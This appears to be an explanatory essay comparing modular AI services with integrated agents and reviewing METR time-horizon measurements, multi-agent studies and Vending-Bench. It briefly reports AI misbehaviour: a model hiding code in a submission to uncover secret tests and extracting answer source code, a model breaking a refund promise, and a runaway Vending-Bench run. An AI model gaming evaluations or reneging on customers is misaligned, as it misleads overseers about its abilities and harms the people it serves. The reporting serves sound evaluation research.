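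If AGI does need a new idea, that idea could still come soon. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs an advance as large as the one that produced language models, which he dates to nine years ago, or as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to sixteen. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In a formula that fits his figures, if the last such advance came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of an advance as large as language models therefore reaches one quarter after three years and one half after nine. For one as large as deep learning, those times are a little over five years and sixteen years.

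The formula uses no information about AI, and its result depends on the starting date chosen. It also counts any large advance as the one needed, though the next big idea might improve something other than continual learning. Alexander thinks the true wait would be shorter than the formula suggests, because there are now far more researchers and AI is beginning to help them. He adds that laboratories have little reason to try new methods while the old ones still improve with scale, and that if progress stalled they would quickly go through the proposals they already have.

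## Systems assembled from parts compared with single integrated models

The meadow loop can manage a two-year project only if its plan maker already has broad knowledge of grass, contractors and parish councils, as a general language model does. If the council had only narrow services, such as soil testing, booking contractors and writing letters, somebody would still have to work out how to combine them to create a meadow. So the general ability of an agent made of services might come from the way they are joined, or from one very general component among them. If it comes from the component, then building the services already includes most of what people find hard about building AGI.

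### The service that directs the others

In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) argues that Drexler faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo gave writing his post as an example of a task that doesn't divide well. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on much of his other knowledge, and changed as he went along. He couldn't see how CAIS would divide the work of understanding an idea among several services or, if a single service did it, how that service would work with the one writing the essay.

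Ngo objected to requiring people to specify a general AI's parts, or even to understand them, because a system that learned its own internal structure would probably do better. He did not claim that general AI can't have parts. If we drop the requirement and count any useful computation as a service, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and we can no longer conclude that a system is safe because it is a collection of services. Ngo also thought that merging services would be efficient because many of them would need the same mental faculties.

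Ngo's most relevant point here is about allocation: even with plenty of good bounded modules, combining them for a new task takes a broad understanding of the world. He imagined an overseer service trained to do the combining. It would need superhuman planning ability and a great deal of knowledge. It would probably also need training episodes with no fixed limit on length, because it would have to carry out and monitor long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them.

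This overseer has a harder task than Shah's plan maker. Besides deciding what should happen next, it must determine what each service is good at and when an answer is unreliable. If Ngo is right, a complete set of services contains one component that is already most of an AGI. Dai's conclusion would still hold, but the general ability would not have come from connecting modest parts.

Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case their disagreement is about how competitive that would be. When they discussed the post, Shah agreed that the crux is how well such tasks can be divided. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to Drexler's forecast that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. He suggested that a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well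 enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do.

### How many links the parts need

Drexler argues in section 17 of his report that most complex tasks consist of different subtasks that interact little, so separate services can handle them. In section 38 he adds the advantages of specialisation and the division of labour. In his emails to Shah he listed competencies including organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek, particle physics and traffic planning, and said that direct links between them are likely to be sparse. He thought this was due to the tasks themselves and had nothing to do with the limits of human minds.

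The difficulty of joining competencies into one system depends heavily on how many links they need. A hundred competencies form 4,950 pairs. If every pair has to exchange information in ways that nobody can write down, only a single network trained on everything is likely to work. If each competency needs direct links to only three others, there are at most 300 links to design, and an AI service could help design them.

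In Section 39, Drexler describes how the system matches requests to services. He pictures a space in which similar tasks lie close together and services cover it like tiles. Each request goes to the nearest services, and a service that develops other services fills any gaps. The services together cover the whole space, so the system is general even though no single service is. The council's question about why yellow rattle failed on the north half would fall near soil science. But the request for a meadow doesn't fall near any one service. Something first has to break it into thirty smaller requests and put them in a sensible order, which is the work Ngo gave to the overseer.

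Shah had objected that networks trained end to end, meaning on the final result of a whole task, tend to beat systems with a designed structure. Drexler replied that a broad set of tasks has many different ends, so it makes little sense to train the whole set "end to end". He thought the idea came from narrow systems, where the services form a single chain. He also allowed for much closer connections between services than people usually imagine. Developers could jointly train parts that often work together, and the parts could exchange strings of numbers that no person can read. Shah answered that this would make the system more opaque, and that removing the boundaries between parts would remove the safety advantages too. Closer connections would also make an assembled system harder to tell apart from an AGI agent.

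Shah suspected that the links look sparse only because human minds are limited, though he said he didn't know how to argue for it. Another commenter suggested training one network to play Mario and another to translate Greek, connecting their internal layers, and seeing whether training makes any use of the connections.

Language models are a rough version of that experiment, since one network learns Greek, particle physics and programming together. They show that a single network can hold many competencies, as Drexler conceded in 2023. They don't show that the competencies improve one another much, because a large enough network could store them mostly separately. The plan maker probably needs a network with basic knowledge of everything the project involves, so that it can detect when the soil test should change the order for seeds. That is a more ordinary requirement than linking Greek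 to physics.

### Replacement as resources grow

About two years after summarizing Drexler's report, Shah argued that both sides are right at different times. For any task, he said, an integrated system beats a structured one given enough data, computing power and model size, at least on the kind of cases it was trained on. With less than that, the structured system usually does better. Harder tasks require more of these resources, so at any given time structured systems perform the most complex tasks that AI can do. As resources grow, integrated systems replace structured ones on those tasks, and people assemble new structured systems for harder tasks. He expected this to continue up to human-level AI and a little beyond, and didn't claim to know what would happen after that.

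How fast integrated systems catch up with assembled ones depends on how steeply the computing power needed for training rises with the length of the task. If it rises with the square of the length, as in the simple estimate for training on one reward at the end, a hundred times more computing power lets an integrated system learn tasks only ten times longer. People could then keep assembling systems from parts for the longest projects for a long time, even if integrated systems eventually replaced every one of them.

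Shah's view is hard to refute, because whenever a structured system performs better, he can say that the integrated model hasn't had enough resources yet. But his view predicts that any particular structure will help less as models improve.

It also narrows his conjecture about the missing idea. Even in 2019, when he doubted that known techniques could produce a long-term planner, he told Dai that it seemed a lot easier to hook up bounded services to do what an AGI agent could do. The obstacle he had in mind applies only to the integrated agent. A composed agent could match those abilities first without the new idea, and an integrated agent would replace it later if somebody found the idea or if ordinary growth turned out to be enough.

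### One model underneath many services

Matthew Barnett, who had criticised Drexler's report in 2023 for neglecting foundation models, used an invented example to show how much a shared model changes the economics. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost $1.009 trillion. Companies would then go quickly from automating almost nothing to almost everything.

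Barnett still expected specialised services, because a large general model costs more to run than a small one. A firm that only wanted translations would compress the model until it could do little besides translate, but one that wanted an AI chief executive might pay for the most general model it could get.

If most services are built from a few general models, they are easier to connect, because they all read and write ordinary language and share most of their concepts. But services built from the same model also share its faults. One commenter pointed out that redundancy protects a system only if its components fail at different times, and that a market with very few base models makes this less likely. Drexler's planners and critics would often share a base model.

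Commenters also argued at length about whether Drexler's picture had held up. Barnett had credited him with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. A critic replied that this was false in the sense that mattered, because the copies of ChatGPT were identical, had the same memories and largely the same values, and showed no sign of forming factions. He said the field could have developed a market of modular tools but had instead produced three big laboratories with three big models.

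Barnett answered that the copies of GPT-4 didn't act together, and that each was a bounded service of the kind Drexler described, with values that depended partly on the prompt. The critic accused him of changing what he meant by a unified entity, and they ended by discussing bets. Another participant recalled Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building, so having only a handful of laboratories doesn't contradict his view.

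Both descriptions of GPT-4 seem accurate, since its knowledge was in one network and its activity was spread across millions of separate conversations. The critic's point about the single network matters more for judging how hard it is to build an agent, because producing the network costs a laboratory a fortune, while an amateur can write the software that connects its copies.

### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

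Researchers can test part of this by giving the same tasks to one agent and to a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. They kept the tools and instructions the same and matched the total number of rounds that each system could use. The results depended heavily on the task. Averaged over the models, the success rates on two of the six sets were:

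| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Crafting objects in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35% | 57% |
| Team with a coordinator | 63% | 28% |
| Team that discusses as equals | 61% | 33% |
| Team with a coordinator and discussion | 60% | 35% |
| Team whose members never talk | about 55% | 17% |

In the financial tasks, agents can work in parallel. One reads the regulatory filings, another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. The best team beat the single agent by 81 per cent in relative terms. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by between 39 and 70 per cent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one member research the recipe and another check the inventory, though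 any agent could see both at once, and used its budget on messages. Across all six sets of tasks and all the teams, the average change from the single agent's performance was −0.3 per cent.

A two-year project resembles the Minecraft tasks in one way, because what the council should do in the second October depends on what came up in the first summer. But crafting a wall takes only a few moves, so these figures are evidence about dependence between steps and show very little about planning far ahead.

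The experiment also doesn't compare narrow services with a general system. Every member of every team was a copy of the same general model that worked alone in the top row, so the experiment varied how the work was organised while keeping the models equally general. It therefore tests Drexler's claim about the division of labour, but not his claim that the services doing the work can be narrow.

Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This roughly fits Shah's view that structure helps while the model is weak. But the rule is shaky, because the statistical effect behind it disappears under a stricter correction that Kim and colleagues applied themselves, as Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*

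Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, and none of the gains it predicted appeared. They ran about 7,950 conversations in which a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company dealt with either one agent or a team of three. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than the single agent by 28 percentage points on average, and by 13 and 22 points on the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain. With no budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

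The researchers report a flaw in this team. The planner was never given descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its instructions to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a well-designed team could do. But it illustrates Ngo's point about the overseer, because the service that assigned the work lacked information about what the others could do.

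Many earlier reports of successful teams made an unfair comparison, because the teams used more tokens than the single agents they were compared with. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) calculates how many separate attempts one agent could make with the same tokens. Suppose five agents answer a question, then each revises its answer after reading the other four, and the question and each answer are equally long. The model runs ten times, which uses as many tokens as ten separate attempts. In the second round, the agents also read twenty answers in total. Each answer is half as long as an attempt, which includes both the question and an answer, so this reading adds the equivalent of ten more attempts. The fair comparison is therefore with one agent that tries twenty times and takes the most common answer.

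Five attempts by a single agent are often enough to match a team of agents. In one set of experiments that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a simple vote among the five agents' first answers, taken before any discussion, 74.7 per cent. Across nine published studies, teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those, the team only tied or lost when the single agent could also sample several answers.

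Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team. A message written from some evidence can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence does, so an agent that reads all the evidence and uses it perfectly gains nothing from another agent's summary. In their experiments with three families of models, single agents matched or beat teams when both could use the same number of thinking tokens.

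*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) is the closest test of Shah's pair of services. It compares one agent with a team that includes a planner and an executor. The model's weights stayed fixed, and an automatic search improved each system in other ways. The single agent gained 9.7 percentage points and the team 11.2, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the team was allowed two to three times as much computing power, both succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time. Separating the planner from the executor added no measurable ability, which suggests that the single agent was already doing both jobs.

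### When handing over the work pays

But no agent makes perfect use of a long record. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares the resulting loss with the loss from passing work on. Its hypothetical example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step.

The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400 to the record. Mistakes become more likely as the record grows. A fresh agent fails about 1 per cent of the time, while an agent that has worked alone fails about 5 per cent of the time at the 22nd transaction and 19 per cent at the hundredth. An agent can instead write a 300-token summary and hand over to a fresh copy, but each handover reduces the chance of success by about 2 per cent.

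We define the loss at each step as −ln(1 − *ε*), where *ε* is the chance of failing at that step, so that losses add. With these figures, an agent working alone has a loss of 0.007 + 0.002*t* at transaction *t*. Over *L* transactions, the losses total 0.007*L* + 0.001*L*(*L* + 1), which grows with the square of *L*, and the chance of finishing without a mistake is *e* to the power of minus that total. If a fresh agent takes over every five transactions, the total grows only in proportion to *L*, because no agent's record gets longer than five transactions.

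| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen chose these numbers for illustration, but they also tested the idea on a real model. They measured how its accuracy fell as the record grew and how much accuracy each handover lost. From those measurements alone, they predicted that handing over would start to improve results at ten transactions. Handing over did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They used only one task and one model, and ran no tests short enough to show where handing over starts to help.

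This explains how a team can help even when its members are identical. Each copy gets a short record to read, which makes up for the model's weakness with long ones. If the model read long records as well as it reads short ones, the advantage would disappear, as Shah's view implies. The handovers in the ledger are also easy, because a balance and a few notes are enough to continue. Somebody also has to find the right places to divide a task. Anchan and Sen cite a result in which a division of labour designed by experts raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5, while systems that designed their own division failed at it.

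### A network as the first AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind side with Drexler on the form general AI may first take. They argue that AGI, by which they mean the ability to do any task that people routinely do, could first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this patchwork AGI.

In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent receives the request. It asks the second to find news and company filings, the third to extract the figures and the fourth to run the calculations, then writes up the results.

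The main argument for expecting AGI to be assembled from parts is economic. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so firms buy cheaper models that are good enough, and demand supports many specialized models. Progress then comes largely from getting better at sending each job to the right one. Common communication standards make it cheaper to connect agents. If connecting them stays expensive, the network stays sparse and general ability arrives later. General ability could also arrive suddenly if somebody introduces a much better way of distributing work among existing agents.

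The example is less convincing than the economic argument. Kim and colleagues used similar financial tasks, and their single agents completed about a third of them. The team did far better, but the gain was in reliability at something one agent could already sometimes do. The agent that divides up the report also has to know what a financial report needs, so it plays the same role as Ngo's overseer.

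Tomašev and colleagues think a network might work without a central coordinator, with agents finding, borrowing or buying each other's skills. METR reported in August 2026 that separately run agents had coordinated although nobody had designed a coordinator for them. That makes the suggestion more plausible, but the ability to coordinate is far short of the ability to do every task.

They acknowledge that AGI might arrive without anyone noticing. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. People might also belong to such a network, doing narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives.

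If they are right, AGI doesn't need an idea that unifies everything in one system, which counts against Drexler's claim about breakthroughs but supports his picture of services. A sceptic could say that the better way of distributing work is itself the missing idea, but CAIS would need that idea too, because it is about running services. A network that can do any task also doesn't necessarily pursue a goal for years. Tomašev and colleagues compare such networks both to corporations, which pursue goals, and to markets, which have none of their own.

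### The port of Bun

A large programming job from 2026 shows how the credit is divided in practice. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, published an account of porting it, or re-creating it in a new form that behaves as before. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one supervising engineer and about 50 workflows (programmed sequences of work for AI agents).

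The engineer can't have checked the code line by line, because reading it once at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than 18 days. So the model must have done nearly all the detailed work, including making the many small judgements about what each piece of the old program was for. The same workflows would probably have produced a very large amount of broken code if they had used GPT-4 instead of a 2026 model, much as AutoGPT kept running without finishing anything.

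The workflows made it possible to work at this scale. At roughly ten tokens a line, the code alone comes to more than five million tokens, so it made sense to give each agent a manageable piece and a short record, as in the ledger. The workflows could also run many agents at once. The workflow software doesn't need to understand programming to do any of this, but without it a single run of the model would have had to do everything in sequence.

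The engineer's contribution is harder to measure. One person watching 50 workflows can't do much of the work, but can notice that a type of mistake keeps recurring and change the instructions. A few such corrections might decide whether the project succeeds. Sumner's account describes only one project and no attempt without the engineer, so nobody can say how far the system would have got by itself. Sumner also has an interest in the result, because Anthropic, which sells coding agents, has owned Bun since December 2025.

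A port suits this approach unusually well. The old program defines what the new one should do, its files offer a way to divide the work, and a test can reveal a mistake within minutes. In those respects, a port is more like the financial tasks than the meadow. The system worked for 11 days, but almost all of its decisions could be checked sooner than that. People made the decision to port Bun, which depended on what would happen over the following years.

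## What measurements of long tasks show and what would decide the dispute

If long-term planning needs a missing idea, AI agents should fail at tasks beyond some length, even as models of the usual kind improve. The port of Bun can't show whether that happens, because it was one job with one set of models. METR's results are better suited to checking this, because METR has tested many models on much the same tasks.

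### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and security to do each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no usable human time for a task, a researcher estimates one.

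AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to each model's results. As METR (2026) explained in a note in March, the curve gives the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. Written out, it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* and *β* are the two numbers that best fit that model's passes and fails. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80 per cent point, set *p* to 0.8. Then (*t*/*h*)^*β* must equal 1/4, and *t* = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

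For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50 per cent point is 12 hours and the 80 per cent point is about 70 minutes, so *β* is about 0.6. The formula gives Opus 4.6 a 3 per cent chance of finishing a job that takes a person two working years, but METR has no task longer than 30 hours and so has no evidence about a job of that length.

METR counts work as one task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

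A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks that are all as long as its 50 per cent horizon. On tasks of an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The series up to late 2026

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
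| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (added May 2026) | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

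METR changed its methods several times while the series was growing. In January 2026, it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different testing software (METR, 2026). The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35 per cent and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although neither model had changed. As a result, the doubling time since the start of 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, while the doubling time since 2019 remained about 196 days.

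In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too shallow, which overstated strong models' horizons at 50 per cent and understated them at 80 per cent. The correction lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to a fifth. The table's figures for models up to Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

Opus 4.6's measured horizon depends heavily on a few tasks. It solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so, as the newsletter Understanding AI notes, the results put almost no upper bound on its ability. If METR leaves out the tasks that are publicly available online, the horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a handful of optimisation problems from AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Task lengths are also uncertain. METR thinks that four fifths of its researchers'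 estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, and that the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more secure than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. He couldn't test for the bias that would arise if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, as it may have done, and this could change the doubling time too.

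By the summer of 2026, the suite could no longer give a usable figure for a leading model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. In one task, the model hid code in a trial submission to find out what the secret tests were. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. What METR does with such attempts determines the result:

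| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five working years. These results therefore don't establish whether success drops off beyond forty hours.

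### Working time and planning horizon

Even a perfect measure of time horizons would leave out much of what Shah was asking about. A time horizon is an amount of human labour, not a measure of how far ahead a system plans. METR (2026) warned in January that people often mistake it for the length of time an AI system can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

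A person who organised the council's meadow might spend forty hours on it over two years, writing letters, ordering seed and counting flowers. METR would class that as a forty-hour task, the same as repairing a program if the repair took forty hours. But the programmer finds out within the week whether the repair works. The most important decision for the meadow, to sow yellow rattle in October, takes an experienced gardener less than a minute and can't be checked until the following spring at the earliest.

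METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a program can score. In its January note, METR (2026) points out that the tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system could stand in for an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job unaided. Results on these tasks can't answer that question, and doing the job unaided would require much more planning.

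### Longer and less tidy tests

Running a simulated business comes closer to a long project. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500. Each model had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it ended with $844.

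But even the better models had runs that collapsed. They misread delivery dates, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its stock as delivered before it had arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't cluster around the point where the context window filled up, so lack of memory doesn't explain them well.

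Later models stayed coherent for longer. In the second version of the test, which runs for a simulated year, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000. It also found that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, so a higher balance does not always mean better management.

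A year of selling snacks has a long run length, but its planning horizon is probably much shorter. Most decisions succeed or fail within a few weeks, and a shop that reorders whatever sold last week can do fairly well. The rising scores are good evidence that models now stay coherent for longer, but weaker evidence about how well they make decisions whose results come a year later.

Research is harder in this respect, since somebody has to choose a line of work before knowing whether it will succeed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

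We might expect this result if models execute well and plan badly, but two papers are a very small sample. A research project can also fail because the agent doesn't know what specialists would find interesting, which may have nothing to do with planning far ahead.

METR has added tasks of this sort to its own tests. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes some tasks that are far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account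 of the update.

The models fell short even at scoring arguments, which is not a long task. Part of their apparent difficulty with long projects may therefore come from work that no program can grade. In ordinary jobs, long projects and work of this kind nearly always go together, because the longer a project takes, the fewer of its decisions anyone can check the same day.

Companies' figures on their own work avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but they include work that people helped with. In September 2026, OpenAI published data in *Research acceleration* on how its agents did on tasks inside the company. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. An agent that succeeds with help hasn't necessarily planned anything, because the person may have done the disputed part, which is noticing that a plan has failed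 and changing it. Or the person may only have answered a question about what was wanted, which any new colleague would also have asked.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses the same data and a later update to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths he derives from METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap arises because METR times testers who know little about the project they are given. Naam says an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a factor of three or four.

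He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. But researchers may well give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. And a lack of long-term planning can hardly explain why an agent fails at a 16-minute job.

Anthropic's data might help, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (The Indian Express, 2026) summarises the main findings: Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, AI accounted for most of the acceleration, and human researchers remained in control, using the models largely as assistants. These findings show that AI can greatly speed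 up long projects while people still decide their direction.

### What each view predicts

Shah didn't turn his conjecture into a forecast about test results, so anyone testing it has to derive one. If long-term planning is a separate step, success should fall sharply beyond some task length, even when agents perform each action reliably. Putting a better model into the same scaffold shouldn't help much past that point. When agents do get past it, someone should be able to name the idea that made the difference. If there is no separate step, ability at long tasks should rise smoothly with ability at short ones, through methods developers already know.

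To be evidence of a harder breakthrough, a fall in success on longer tasks has to be steeper than mistakes on single steps can explain, since the half-life model also predicts almost no success on tasks many times longer than the horizon. METR's curve is poorly suited to detecting a steeper fall because its formula assumes a smooth decline.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the older suite, shows that a fitted curve can hide a sharp drop in success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60 per cent of tasks of one to two hours and on none of two to four hours, but the fitted curve showed a gentle slope with a horizon of 59 minutes. The drop, seen in the spring of 2025, is weak evidence for a separate planning step. GPT-5 was completing many tasks of two to four hours within months, and the suite had so few of them that the drop may have been an accident of which ones METR had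 chosen.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and instead estimates the shape of the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a new kind of difficulty began at, say, eight hours, we would expect the line to turn upwards there, but it doesn't clearly do so.

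METR's March note contains another hint, which is that progress on long tasks has not stalled. METR compared several ways of drawing the curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results. The best predictions came from giving every model the same *β*, so that models differ only in *h*. If models had kept improving at short tasks but stopped improving at long ones, their curves would get steeper from one model to the next, and a single *β* would fit badly. But METR's estimates of each model's *β* are noisy, and a shared value might predict better for that reason alone, even if the curves differ.

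The evidence on scaffolds is stronger. On the same tasks and with the same testing software, the horizon was 6 minutes with GPT-4o and 270 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, 45 times as long. Moving a model from METR's old testing software to the new version changed its horizon by about a third at most. METR adjusts the scaffold somewhat for each model, so the comparison isn't strict, but nearly all of the improvement must have come from the models.

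It is less clear what changed inside the models. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. None of these is a single new idea. But the horizon has doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period, and developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason around then. Someone could reasonably argue that this training method was such an idea, and that it was introduced during the period METR's chart covers.

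| | If planning is a separate step | If it is not | Evidence so far | What confounds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Success drops sharply beyond some length, despite reliable steps | Success declines gradually, and each better model moves the whole curve | No lasting drop up to about 30 hours; Fithian finds a nearly straight line above 30 minutes | Few long tasks, most with estimated lengths; all give quick feedback |
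| A better model in a fixed scaffold | Little gain on long tasks | Large gain on long tasks | From 6 to 270 minutes on the same tasks | Training methods changed between models; METR adjusts its scaffolds |
| The source of progress | An idea that somebody can name | Known methods and more of them | Kwa and colleagues credit mostly reliability and adapting to mistakes | Training to reason may have been the idea; companies keep their methods secret |
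| Open-ended projects | Good engineering but poor direction, even in the newest models | Poor direction now, improving along with everything else | Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed twice; scores on Vending-Bench rose | Lack of judgement may have little to do with length; in companies, people supervise |

So far the results favour the view that there is no separate step, at least for tasks that take a person up to about a day, but they give little reason for confidence about a two-year plan. Two years of work is about 4,000 hours for one person, more than 130 times the longest task in the suite that produced nearly all these figures. Forecasts based on time horizons have to rely on assumptions about tasks between those lengths.

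### An experiment that would separate the views

A better test would vary how long a decision takes to show its effect and keep everything else the same. Suppose an agent runs a simulated plant nursery for 100 weeks. Each week, it can either sell a tray of plants for £1 at once or sow a tray that brings in £3 after *D* weeks. A simple program that looks fewer than *D* weeks ahead leaves the £3 out of its calculation, so it always sells and ends with £100. A program that looks ahead to the end sows for the first 100 − *D* weeks and sells during the last *D*. It earns 3(100 − *D*) + *D* = 300 − 2*D* pounds.

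| Delay before a sowing pays | Short-sighted program | Far-sighted program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | £100 | £290 |
| 10 weeks | £100 | £280 |
| 25 weeks | £100 | £250 |
| 50 weeks | £100 | £200 |

If an agent earned close to £280 when the delay was ten weeks, but only £100 when it was fifty, its planning horizon would lie between ten and fifty weeks. This test would directly measure the planning horizon, which METR's working time leaves out. The agent makes 100 decisions whatever the delay, so small mistakes adding up couldn't produce the difference.

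This simple version of the puzzle is too easy, because a language model would calculate the right answer at any delay. A useful test would need dozens of crops that affect one another, with invented names so that the model can't rely on gardening books. The agent would have to work out the delays from its own sales records, as the council's plan maker had to learn about the north half of the field.

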